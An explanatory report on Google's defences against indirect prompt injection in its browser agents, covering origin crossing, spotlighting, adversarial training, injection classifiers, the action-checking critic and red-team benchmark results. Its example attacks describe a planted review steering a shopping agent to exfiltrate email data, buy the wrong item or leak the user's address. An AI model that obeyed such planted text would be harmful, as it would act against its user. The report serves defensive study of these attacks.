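# How Google protects its browser and computer-use agents against prompt injection: Gemini in Chrome, Project Mariner and the Computer Use model

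## Browser agents, planted instructions and the Google products involved

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's request. Google has built several on Gemini, its family of AI models. By the end of 2026, one ran inside the Chrome browser and another on Google's servers, and outside developers could build their own through a programming interface. Tabriz writes in *The new era of browsing* that early testers of Chrome's agent had it fill in online forms, file expense reports and get quotes from plumbers.

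All of this exposes the agent to untrusted content, meaning anything it reads that the user did not write, such as pages, reviews, adverts and embedded frames. If someone plants instructions in that content and the agent follows them, the agent works for the attacker while logged in as the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instructions in content the agent will read instead of typing them into the agent. Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, called it the primary new threat to all agentic browsers, and an open challenge. Google trains Gemini to resist planted text and surrounds the model with other safeguards, which scan pages, check each action, limit which sites the agent can use, or stop to ask the user.

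### The loop, and why page text can steer it

A browser agent repeats a cycle that Google's developer documentation breaks into four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen. The model replies with one proposed action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing. The program carries out that action in the browser. Then it takes a new screenshot, sends it to the model and waits for the next proposal.

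The model proposes each click as a position on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, and the program converts that position to pixels. On a screen of 1,440 by 900, a click at 450 across and 120 down lands at pixel 648 by 108. Newer Gemini models attach a short statement of intent, for instance that the click is meant to select a search box. According to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), the model also receives a history of its recent actions and, after each step, the address of the current page. The cycle ends when the agent finishes the task, an error occurs, or a safety response or the user stops it.

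Chrome's own agent follows the same pattern, with the browser in place of the developer's program. Its main model, the planner, reads page content and proposes the next action. In both cases, ordinary software carries out the actions the model proposes, and several of Google's safeguards operate between the proposal and the action.

Browser agents are vulnerable to planted instructions because the model chooses each action based on the user's request, the record of the task so far and the content of the page, all taken together. The software may send these in separate fields, but the model processes them as a whole. If it gives the user's words priority over the page's, that is a result of training and prompting, and no rule in the software guarantees it. Using screenshots does not solve the problem, because the model reads words in an image as readily as words in text.

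A shopping agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds on a page, because it has to follow some of them to reach the checkout, such as those to choose a size, pick a delivery option or enter a discount code. The model must therefore judge whether each instruction belongs to the task, and attackers write planted text to make that judgement fail. Parker accepts that a planner exposed to web content is "inherently vulnerable". In a later post on a different agent, *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, Google concedes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, cannot solve the problem alone.

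The loop also makes planted text more dangerous. A chatbot that follows it gives a bad answer, which the user may notice, but an agent takes an action, receives a screenshot of the result and continues from there, so one planted sentence can set off a series of steps.

### Origins, and how an agent crosses them

For decades, browsers have dealt with hostile pages by keeping sites apart. They separate pages by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. In `https://shop.example/shirts/blue`, the scheme is `https`, the host is `shop.example`, and the port is 443, which the address leaves out because it is the default for `https`. The path, `/shirts/blue`, is not part of the origin. All the shop's pages at that host therefore share one origin, including the user's account page and the customer reviews. The user's webmail at `mail.example` has a different origin because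 its host is different, and so does `help.shop.example`, even if the same company runs it.

Under the browser's same-origin policy, a script running on a page from one origin cannot read content from another origin unless the other origin permits it. A malicious script on the shop's page could make the browser send a request to the webmail site, but the browser would not let the script read the inbox in the response.

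Chrome's Site Isolation feature guards against attackers who find a bug in the browser itself. It runs pages from different sites in separate operating-system processes, so if a page takes control of its own process, that process's memory does not contain another site's data. A "site" is slightly broader than an origin. For example, `shop.example` and `help.shop.example` are different origins but the same site.

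Both protections constrain the code on web pages, but an agent reads pages as the user would. In one step it can open the user's webmail, where the browser is already logged in, and the text of a message becomes part of what the model has read. In the next step it can type that text into a form on a third site. No script has read data across origins and no process has accessed another's memory, so the browser handles these steps as ordinary visits by the user.

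Parker writes that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, can create "what is effectively a Site Isolation bypass". He adds that the impact can be severe in a local browser such as Chrome, where the agent has access to the user's logged-in sites. Confining the agent to a single site would prevent this but make it much less useful, since a user may want it to collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a basket at a grocer. Chrome instead uses a list of permitted origins for each task, which Parker calls Agent Origin Sets.

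Attackers can also attempt an injection without breaking into a website or finding a bug in Chrome. A shop normally strips any code out of customer reviews, so the browser only displays them as text, but text alone can carry instructions to an agent. Anyone who can post a review can therefore attempt an injection. Adverts offer a similar route. An advert often sits in an embedded frame with its own origin, and the browser keeps scripts in that frame away from the surrounding page, but a screenshot combines the shop's own text, the reviews and the advert into one picture. Parker lists reviews and third-party frames among the possible routes for injection, and he reports that Chrome's testing prioritises social media posts and adverts because they reach so many people.

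### One shopping task, three attacks

Suppose a user has logged in to the shop at `shop.example` and asks the agent to buy the cheapest blue T-shirt under $20. (Parker's post also illustrates Chrome's agent with a T-shirt purchase, in which the agent puts shirts in the cart and stops for the user's help.) The agent searches, sorts by price and reads a few product pages, including their reviews. One review contains text planted by an attacker, and what happens next depends on the attacker's goal.

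In the off-task attack, the review sends the agent to the user's webmail to copy private data to another site. This is the most alarming of the three outcomes and also the easiest to notice, because buying a shirt doesn't require reading email and the attack spans three origins: the shop with the review, the webmail with the data and the site that receives it.

The in-task attack is much harder to notice. The review makes the agent buy the attacker's product or send the order to another address. The agent stays on the shop's site and takes the same steps the user asked for, opening a product page, filling the basket, setting an address and paying. The planted text can also look harmless. A review that recommends a different shirt is normal there, and it is hard to say when a recommendation aimed at a machine becomes a hijacking.

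In the same-site leak, the review makes the agent post the user's saved address in a new public review on the same shop. The address moves from a private account page to one the attacker can read. Both pages belong to one origin, so a rule about which sites may exchange data does not stop the leak. But the user never asked the agent to post a review, and in that respect the leak is more like the off-task attack than the in-task one.

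### Where Google's agents run

How much an attacker can gain depends heavily on which browser the agent controls and which accounts that browser is logged in to. Google's products differ in both respects, and one of them changed over its lifetime.

Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind presented Project Mariner as an early research prototype in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* in December 2024. It worked through an extension in the tester's own Chrome and could type, scroll or click only in the active tab. Google reported a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of complete tasks on real websites, but said the prototype was slow and not always accurate. In the same announcement, Google warned of malicious instructions hidden in emails, documents or websites.

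Google's *How to use Project Mariner* describes a later version that ran up to ten tasks at once on virtual machines, which are software-simulated computers on a server, instead of on the user's own machine. The user watched through a live view. When a site required a password or payment details, Mariner might pause and ask the user to take control and enter them. Google shut the project down on 4 May 2026. Its technology went into the Gemini programming interface and a product called Gemini Agent, according to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026).

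Developers got the underlying ability in October 2025, when Google released the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, versions of which had also been powering Mariner. In June 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced that Google had built the same ability into one of its main general-purpose models and extended it to mobile and desktop screens. Google's documentation now labels the 2.5 model as legacy and uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples. In all these versions, Google supplies the model and a safety check on proposed actions, while the developer supplies the browser, including any logins the agent can use. Google recommends running that browser in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine, and advises against using the feature for tasks that involve sensitive data.

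Of these products, Chrome's agent could do the most harm if attacked, because the agent acts in the browser where people already bank and read their mail. Google published its security design in December 2025, before the wider launch. Google launched the agent as auto browse on 28 January 2026 for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026). With the user's permission, the agent can log in to sites through Google Password Manager, though Parker notes that the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

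The number of people exposed has grown since then. Android phones in the United States came next, as Sood (2026) reported in August in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*. India followed on desktop and Android, according to Business Standard's *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India*. In December, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that the cheaper AI Plus plan now included auto browse in both countries.

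In the newest arrangement, Gemini's agent browses and runs code in Google's cloud, inside what Google calls microVMs, small virtual machines that the hardware isolates from one another. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, it gives the user control of the live cloud browser, and the user logs in and hands control back. The remote browser can keep those logins until the user clears them. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) describes what appears to be the same agent under the name Gemini Tasks, free in more than 190 countries but not in the European Union.

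| Date | Product or step | Where the browser runs | Whose logins it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Project Mariner, first version | The user's own Chrome | The user's existing logins |
| 2025 to 4 May 2026 | Project Mariner, later version | Virtual machines | Those the user enters by taking over |
| 7 October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model | The developer's environment | Whatever accounts the developer connects |
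| 8 December 2025 | Security design for Chrome's agent | The user's own Chrome | The user's existing logins |
| 28 January 2026 | Auto browse: US, AI Pro and Ultra | The user's own Chrome | The user's existing logins, plus Google Password Manager if permitted |
| 24 June 2026 | Computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash, later 3.8 Flash | The developer's browser, phone or desktop | Whatever accounts the developer connects |
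| 18 August 2026 | Auto browse: Android in the US | Chrome on the user's phone | As for auto browse above |
| October 2026 | Auto browse: India | The user's own Chrome | As for auto browse above |
| Late 2026 | Gemini's cloud agent | Google's microVMs | Those the user enters in the remote browser |
| 4 December 2026 | Auto browse: AI Plus in the US and India | The user's own Chrome | As for auto browse above |

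The off-task attack is easier in the user's own Chrome, where webmail is probably already logged in and the hijacked agent only has to go there. In a remote browser, the agent finds a login page unless the user has signed in to webmail there before. This protection is limited, because a user can give the cloud agent access to email by other means. In Google's worked example, the agent searches past billing statements in the user's inbox.

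Moving the browser to an isolated machine does not stop the other two attacks, the in-task attack and the same-site leak. Both need only the shop account, and the user has to provide that login wherever the browser runs, or the agent cannot buy the shirt. GoogleWatchBlog overstates the protection when it credits the isolated machines with "absolute" data security. A microVM protects the user's computer, but Google acknowledges in its own post that the agent inside it still has to process untrusted content.

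## Training and prompting the model to ignore planted instructions

All of these agents have to read untrusted content, so Google tries to make the model itself resist planted instructions. It can write the model's prompt so that page text carries less weight than the user's request. It can also train the model on attacks so that it learns to continue with the user's task. Relying on these measures alone is called model-only hardening. Google does not do this in Chrome, where Parker describes hardening as one layer among several. Hardening still helps there because the other layers don't have to catch attacks that the planner ignores.

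### Spotlighting

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the instructions it should follow. For example, before the shopping agent reads a product's reviews, the software that assembles the prompt changes how the reviews look without changing what they mean. A standing instruction tells the model how to treat text marked this way.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions of spotlighting. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Marking inserts a special character throughout the text, for instance between words. Encoding converts the text into another format that the model can still decode, such as Base64, which represents data with 64 plain characters.

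In June, Google (2026) compared delimiting and encoding in guidance for developers whose agents use WebMCP, a Chrome feature through which websites offer agents ready-made tools. Delimiting adds little text and keeps the prompt readable, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can include it in the planted text, and the model may then treat whatever follows as trusted. Google considers delimiting appropriate for low-risk uses and Base64 for high-risk ones, because Base64 also encodes any markers the attacker has planted, so they no longer match the real ones. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, which lengthens the text by about a third, and Google expects a similar rise in tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

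With either method, the developer also has to explain the marking to the model. Google's sample instruction tells the model to decode the text only to assess it, never to follow commands in it, and to put the user's request first. Parker says Chrome similarly directs its planner to "strongly prefer" user and system instructions over the page, but he does not specify which version of spotlighting Chrome uses.

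Encoding removes an attacker's formatting tricks, but the model still decodes the review and reads what it says. Encoding also suits text better than screenshots, where the review is a patch of pixels beside the shop's own buttons. A developer could label the whole screenshot untrusted, but the label would then cover both the planted review and the checkout button, which the agent needs to do its job.

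Even perfect labels would not stop some in-task attacks. A review that makes a false claim about the cheapest shirt can steer the agent towards another one without giving any instruction, because the agent is still meant to use the review as information. Spotlighting can help more against off-task attacks, which depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

### What Google trains into the model

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and reinforces the desired response, which here is to continue with the user's task. Parker writes that Google used known attacks to train Gemini to resist them. One way to find such attacks is automated red teaming, in which, according to Google DeepMind (2025), an internal team constantly attacks Gemini with automated tools. The company said this was one of the efforts that significantly improved the protection rate against indirect prompt injection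 when Gemini uses tools.

For the Computer Use model of October 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes a different kind of training. The model learned to recognise high-stakes actions, such as buying something, downloading a file or sending a message for the user, and to follow a developer's system instructions to ask the user before taking them.

This may limit the damage when a planted review succeeds, though it does not help the model spot one. In the in-task attack, a model that has picked the wrong shirt might still stop before paying. But the developer has to write the instruction, and the model has to follow it after the attacker has misled it. In the same-site leak, the model would also have to recognise that posting a review is a high-stakes action, which is less obvious than with a payment. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the card that the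 model, in pursuing the user's goal, may rely on unreliable information and instructions on the screen.

In June 2026, Quiros announced "targeted adversarial training" for computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash to reduce some of the risk of prompt injection. He gave no success rates. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had not backed the claim with published research or red-team results.

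The missing detail matters because some kinds of adversarial training work much better than others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from image recognition, where researchers have studied the problem for longer. Models trained on attacks prepared in advance soon failed against new ones. Models became meaningfully robust only when developers generated fresh attacks against them during training, and only to the kinds of attack used. Parker's phrase "known attacks" sounds like the weaker method, though automated red teaming could supply fresh attacks as the model changes. Quiros does not explain which method Google used for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

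### How far hardening gets

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Choquette-Choo, Nasr and colleagues, May 2025) reports Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini using software tools that gave it access to private data and untrusted text. A browser agent's situation is similar but not identical. In the tests, a sophisticated adversary could plant instructions in the untrusted text to make the model mishandle the user's data or permissions. In a post on Gemini's security that month, Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family, but also wrote that indirect prompt injection requires "constant vigilance and multiple layers of defense".

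Several of the people who ran these tests then worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere on *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Nasr and colleagues argue that most defences look strong because their inventors test them on a fixed list of old attacks, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and adjusts. The team imitated this with software that repeatedly generated attacks, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next batch. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

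Most of the twelve defences had originally reported success rates near zero, and the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the results bear directly on Google's methods:

- **Spotlighting:** on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human participants found 265 attacks that worked.
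- **Training on attacks:** Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Adaptive search raised it to 96%.

A related defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, also failed more than 95% of the time. Attackers often got past it by presenting the malicious step as necessary for the user's task. This is a problem for shopping agents, because a real checkout involves many necessary steps.

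Neither result was measured on Chrome. Nasr and colleagues describe the spotlighting they tested as using delimiters, so their figure does not directly cover the Base64 version that Google prefers for high-risk uses. They also deliberately gave their attackers generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how many resources that would take. Still, an adversary who adapts is realistic, because an attacker can run Chrome's agent on their own test pages and watch what it does.

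A public competition in 2026 produced much lower attack success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use, and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google built its first Computer Use model from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the later training may have changed its resistance. The competition also found only a weak link between a model's capability and its robustness, so Google cannot assume that more capable models will be safer.

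The attack success rates of 8.5% and 95% differ partly because they were measured differently. The competition divided successes by all submitted attempts, including bad ones, while the researchers scored attacks from the adaptive search only after many tries at improving them. A model can therefore resist more than 90% of attempts and still be vulnerable to nearly every attacker who keeps trying.

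Google has claimed progress for newer Gemini models without giving a rate. Its *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports "a significant leap in prompt injection robustness as measured by Gray Swan", the security company that ran the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan has held the contest repeatedly since late 2025, with Google DeepMind among its partners, and that its scenarios include the theft of private data and unintended payments. But Gray Swan also makes an automated attack tool, and Google does not specify which test it used.

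Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives results for content safety, tone and unjustified refusals, but no success rate for prompt injection attacks. The 2025 Computer Use model card doesn't give one either. VentureBeat found no such figure for the Gemini 3 models released by the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was already publishing rates for its browser agent. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the improvement was or what the rate was before it.

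### What a low success rate means over many attempts

If each attack attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1%, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The table applies the formula to the highest and lowest rates in the 2026 competition, 8.5% and 0.5%, and to others for comparison.

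| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 693 |

A hundred attempts can mean that an attacker tries 100 different texts on their own copy of the agent, or that 100 users' agents read one review the attacker posted. In the second case, the attacker does not care which user falls victim. A review that works 0.5% of the time would hijack about 50 of 10,000 agents that read it.

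Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. A text that the model ignores once will probably fail again, so 100 copies of a poor attack are much less likely to succeed than 100 different ones. But a text that works once will probably work again, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it on every other user of the same model. The average success rate then badly understates the danger.

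### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Google writes in its WebMCP guidance that the probabilistic nature of language models "makes it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself", even though some models include protections against prompt injection. It adds that a model treats instructions and user data as a single sequence of tokens.

The point about the single sequence is the stronger part of this argument. A developer could remove the randomness from a model's output, so that the same page always produced the same action, and still not know which pages produce a harmful one. Ordinary software can refuse to execute anything that arrives as data, but a language model has to judge from the text itself what counts as a command. Training improves its judgement on examples like those it has seen, while attackers look for examples that are different. Nobody can test every possible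 page, so a low attack success rate in tests is evidence about the attacks tried but doesn't prove that others would fail. Nasr and colleagues likewise note that their methods can show that a defence is broken but can never prove that it is sound.

The usual reply is that security rarely comes with guarantees and that lower success rates still make attacks more expensive. In the table, cutting the rate from 8.5% to 0.5% raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one success from 8 to 139. Each attempt may require a new review, account or advert, and each gives the shop or Google another chance to notice. Parker likewise says Chrome's defences as a whole are meant to make harm "difficult and costly" for attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* does not refute this reply, because it deliberately leaves out the cost of an attack.

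The reply is convincing for casual attackers and for attacks that must be tailored to each victim. It is weaker for a browser whose many users share the same model, because an attacker who finds a working text can reuse it until Google notices and responds. How much this matters depends on what a successful attack gives the attacker. A 0.5% success rate might be tolerable for an agent that compares shirt prices without being logged in to any account, but it is much harder to accept for one that can open the user's email. In the same guidance, Google recommends that developers restrict which origins an agent can reach and ask the user to confirm its actions.

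## Classifiers that scan pages and screenshots

A hardened model still follows some planted instructions, so Google also runs classifiers to detect them. A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here pages with an injection and pages without one. This task is easier than the planner's, which is to choose the next action while processing the attacker's text.

Separating attack detection from browsing helps even when one model could do both. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models web pages containing injections, once to classify and once as part of an ordinary browsing task. When a model followed an injection during the browsing task, even partly, it flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test 74% of the time.

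### What each detector reads and stops

Google has described a detector for each place where its agents now run: the user's Chrome, a developer's own environment and Google's cloud.

Parker writes that Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees. It blocks actions based on content that it judges to have deliberately targeted the model to make it act against the user's goal. The definition has to be this narrow because the agent must follow a shop's ordinary instructions to reach the checkout. Parker doesn't explain how Chrome determines which actions are "based on" the flagged content.

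Developers who use the Gemini API get a different check, described in Google's *Computer use* documentation. It scans the screenshots a developer's program sends for hidden adversarial instructions and blocks execution if it finds any. The scan works with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or later and is off by default. Google's shortest sample program leaves it off, but the longer sample turns it on in every request.

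One advantage of scanning the screenshot is that the classifier gets the same image as the model. A model that works only from screenshots can't read text that an attacker hides in a page's code and the browser never displays. But the classifier must pick out the attack from everything else on the screen.

Google says its classifiers scan search results, web pages, emails and files before any of them reach the cloud agent's planner, and that further checks look for signs of injection while the model reads. Google does not explain whether the system removes a flagged email, cuts only the suspicious part or stops the task.

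| Detector | What it reads | When it runs | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's classifier | Every page the agent sees | In parallel with the planner | Actions based on flagged content |
| The API's screenshot scan | Screenshots the developer sends, if the developer switches it on | Google does not specify the order | Execution |
| The cloud agent's classifiers | Search results, web pages, emails and files | Before the planner reads the content | Google does not specify |

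Chrome also has older protections, Safe Browsing (Google's service for identifying dangerous sites) and a separate AI model on the user's device. These look for what Parker calls "more traditional scams", which deceive people, while the new injection classifier looks for text that targets the agent.

Either kind of attack can occur without the other. A genuine shop with one planted review is not a scam site, so Safe Browsing would probably not warn about it. A fake shop that takes payment and never sends the shirt may contain no text aimed at an agent. The older protections are still useful to agents, which can also end up on fraudulent sites, and Google applies Safe Browsing to the links its cloud agent opens.

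### Scanning alongside the planner or before it

Chrome's arrangement saves time because, if the classifier and the planner start together, each step takes only as long as the slower of the two. Scanning first would add the classifier's time to every step. For the block to work, Chrome presumably has to hold each action until the classifier finishes, so the scan still adds delay when it is slower than the planner.

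How much time this saves depends on the classifier. Chen and colleagues trained small detectors that took 0.08 to 0.21 seconds to scan a page of text and typically 0.18 seconds to scan a screenshot. Over 30 pages, scanning first with the screenshot detector would add about five seconds, which few users would notice. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a large general-purpose model, needed more than 20 seconds per check, which would add over ten minutes across the same 30 pages.

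Because Chrome's classifier runs in parallel with the planner, the planner may already have read a review by the time the classifier flags it. Chrome can block the next action, but the planner also bases later actions on the record of the task so far, and Parker does not explain whether Chrome removes the flagged text from that record. Scanning text before the planner reads it avoids this problem, but only for text the classifier catches.

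When a classifier scans pages before the agent reads them, a false alarm can deprive the agent of a page it needs. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting their text detector in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replacing each flagged page with a notice. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages carrying the original injections. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. When attackers could revise their text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in all, the detector reduced their success rate only from 94% to 84%.

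### How well detectors work on web pages

Google has published no detection rates for any of its three detectors. The closest evidence comes from researchers who tested other detectors on web content.

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built for Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser. Its 14,719 pages are based on text from real websites and cover eleven types of attack and nine ways of placing them. Every page, with or without an attack, also contains harmless text that resembles one, so that a detector cannot score well just by looking for suspicious words.

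In a chart published by The Decoder, Perplexity's own detector has an F1 score of 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 85%. The article describes these figures as the share of attacks caught, but F1 also takes into account the share of alarms that are real, so 91% doesn't mean that 9% of attacks got through. The score fell to 76% for multilingual attacks, and three harmless texts that looked like prompts cut accuracy from 90% to 81%. Attacks in visible parts of the page, such as footers, were harder to detect than those in hidden code comments, so a planted review may also be hard to detect.

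Detectors perform worst when the text contains no command. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve detectors on text and images from published attacks on web agents. Some text detectors caught nearly all the explicit instructions in certain kinds of interface text. The best one caught 61% of malicious forum posts and issue reports, and the other four individual text detectors caught none. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 8% for image captions and interface text that steered the agent without an explicit instruction. When the researchers rewrote the forum posts to remove the commands but keep the aim, the best detector's rate fell from 70% in that test to 36%.

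Training a detector on one type of attack helped it catch that type but not others. One simple detector missed every malicious forum post until Liu and colleagues trained it on some. It then caught 90% of the rest but still missed every other type of attack. This is a problem in practice because attackers keep changing their methods. Chen and colleagues dated the injections in their collection and found new combinations of attack type, placement and goal in every quarter of 2026.

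Their benchmark is the largest of the three, with 38,675 pairs of pages. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection is one that a deployed browser agent came across on a live website between September 2025 and September 2026. Each pair consists of a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector can't score well by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks. Every page is provided as HTML, plain text in Markdown, an accessibility tree (a simplified outline that browsers produce for tools such as screen readers) and a screenshot.

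The table shows some of the results. The shares of injections caught are calculated from the published scores and false-alarm rates, since the test has equal numbers of clean and attacked pages. BrowseSafe-Guard refers to the small detectors that Chen and colleagues trained.

| Detector | View | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 97% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HTML | 98% | 22.7% |
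| BrowseSafe-Guard, set for few false alarms | HTML | 97% | 0.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, set for few false alarms | Markdown | 84% | 0.9% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, standard setting | Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | 83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Screenshot | 25% | 6.7% |

The large general-purpose models caught nearly everything but flagged many clean pages. The small detectors did much better, but Chen and colleagues trained them on pages from the same benchmark, which gives them an advantage they might not have elsewhere. The two Gemini models in the table are general-purpose models, given the same written instructions for spotting injections as the others. They are not Google's own injection classifiers, which Google may train or instruct differently.

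Detection also depends on which view of the page a model scans, even though the researchers checked that each injection survived in all four views. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 95% of injections in HTML but only a quarter in screenshots, though in HTML it also flagged almost half the clean pages. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% in its best text view and 88% if a flag in any of the three text views counted. Good results on text may therefore not carry over to detectors that scan screenshots, as the API's does.

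Less is known about detection across languages. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, most often because an English injection sits on a page in another language. Chen and colleagues list the languages but don't give detection rates for them, so their results don't show whether the weakness on multilingual attacks remains.

### Why most alarms can be false

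Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean pages (an illustrative figure, not Google's). A shopping task that takes the agent through 30 clean pages would then have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of triggering at least one false alarm.

Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection. In a million pages, 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean pages, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

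Even if the detector caught all 100 injections, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one clean page in 10,000, far below any rate in the table. At GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate of 14.3%, a 30-page task would almost certainly trigger at least one false alarm.

Liu and colleagues point out that detectors often scan a page piece by piece, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Their combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless posts and comments. Because an average page has nearly seven of these, they estimated that it would flag about 15.5% of clean pages.

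Chen and colleagues collected about 603,000 pages that the browser agent's deployed classifier had flagged and added others that matched a list of suspicious phrases. After they removed duplicates, three leading AI models voted on whether each page contained a working injection, and only 5.3% of the pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would have been false by this standard. The models that voted can also be wrong, and the company may have set its classifier to flag pages on weak suspicion.

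A detector that raises false alarms can still be useful, depending on what happens after each one. If Chrome drops one action and the planner finds another way to the checkout, the user loses a few seconds. If every alarm ends the task, people will stop using the agent, and developers will have a reason to leave the API's scan switched off. A system can also check doubtful cases twice. According to The Decoder, Perplexity's design uses a fast classifier to scan everything and a slower, more capable model to examine the pages that the first can't classify confidently.

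The 26% figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but they probably cluster. If something in one shop's page template triggers the classifier, it may do so on every product page, so some users would get repeated false alarms while most would get none.

### Detecting the three example attacks

The off-task attack gives a classifier the most evidence, because text that sends an agent to the user's webmail is out of place among comments on fit and fabric. The attack also meets both parts of Chrome's definition, because it targets the model and works against the user's goal. The 61% figure for forum posts suggests that detection is still far from certain.

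The classifier also has to catch the attack on the shop's page, because the inbox and the site that receives the data may contain no planted text for it to find. If the classifier misses the review, safeguards that look at where the agent goes and what it does have to stop the theft.

In the same-site leak, the review has to include an instruction for the agent to post the user's address, which is also an unusual request. A classifier that judges the text is unaffected by both pages sharing an origin. The attacker could make the request less conspicuous by presenting it as the shop's own rule for reviewers. Chen and colleagues frequently found fake policy updates and fake verification requests on live websites, so attackers already use this kind of disguise.

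The in-task attack is harder to detect because the review doesn't need to contain a command. A classifier can look for an order to change the delivery address, but the review could instead make a false claim about which shirt is cheapest, which can also get past spotlighting. The nearest available evidence is the rates of 0% to 8% for text without explicit instructions, though Liu and colleagues measured them on captions and interface text, not reviews.

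BrowseSafe++ hardly tests this case. Chen and colleagues label about 96% of its injections as explicitly worded, and only 65 of its 38,675 attacked pages involve manipulated rankings or reviews, so a detector could miss all 65 and still score well.

It is also unclear whether an injection classifier should flag such a review. A false claim about a price would mislead a human shopper just as easily, and its wording need not be aimed at a machine. Parker accepts that Chrome's classifier "cannot flag everything that might influence the model with malicious intent". A stricter classifier would also flag many honest reviews that recommend another shirt, since the difference is whether the claim is true. To find out, the agent would have to check the price in the basket before it pays.

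## The separate model that checks each action against the user's request

If a classifier misses a planted review, the planner may propose an action that helps the attacker. Chrome therefore uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check whether each proposed action serves the user's request before carrying it out. Because this check doesn't depend on spotting malicious text, it can in principle stop an attack whose wording no detector recognises.

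### From proposal to approval or veto

The planner reads a page and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the basket. The critic receives metadata describing the action and checks whether it serves the user's stated goal. Chrome carries out the action if the critic approves it. If the critic vetoes it, the planner receives feedback and either stops or proposes something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

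Parker writes that the critic receives no unfiltered untrusted content, so a web page cannot poison it directly. Parker mentions only the metadata, but the critic must also receive the user's request in some form to compare the action with it. The critic has less information than the planner, but its task is simpler because it only approves or rejects actions.

Unlike the page classifier, the critic cannot start until the planner has finished, so its running time adds to every step.

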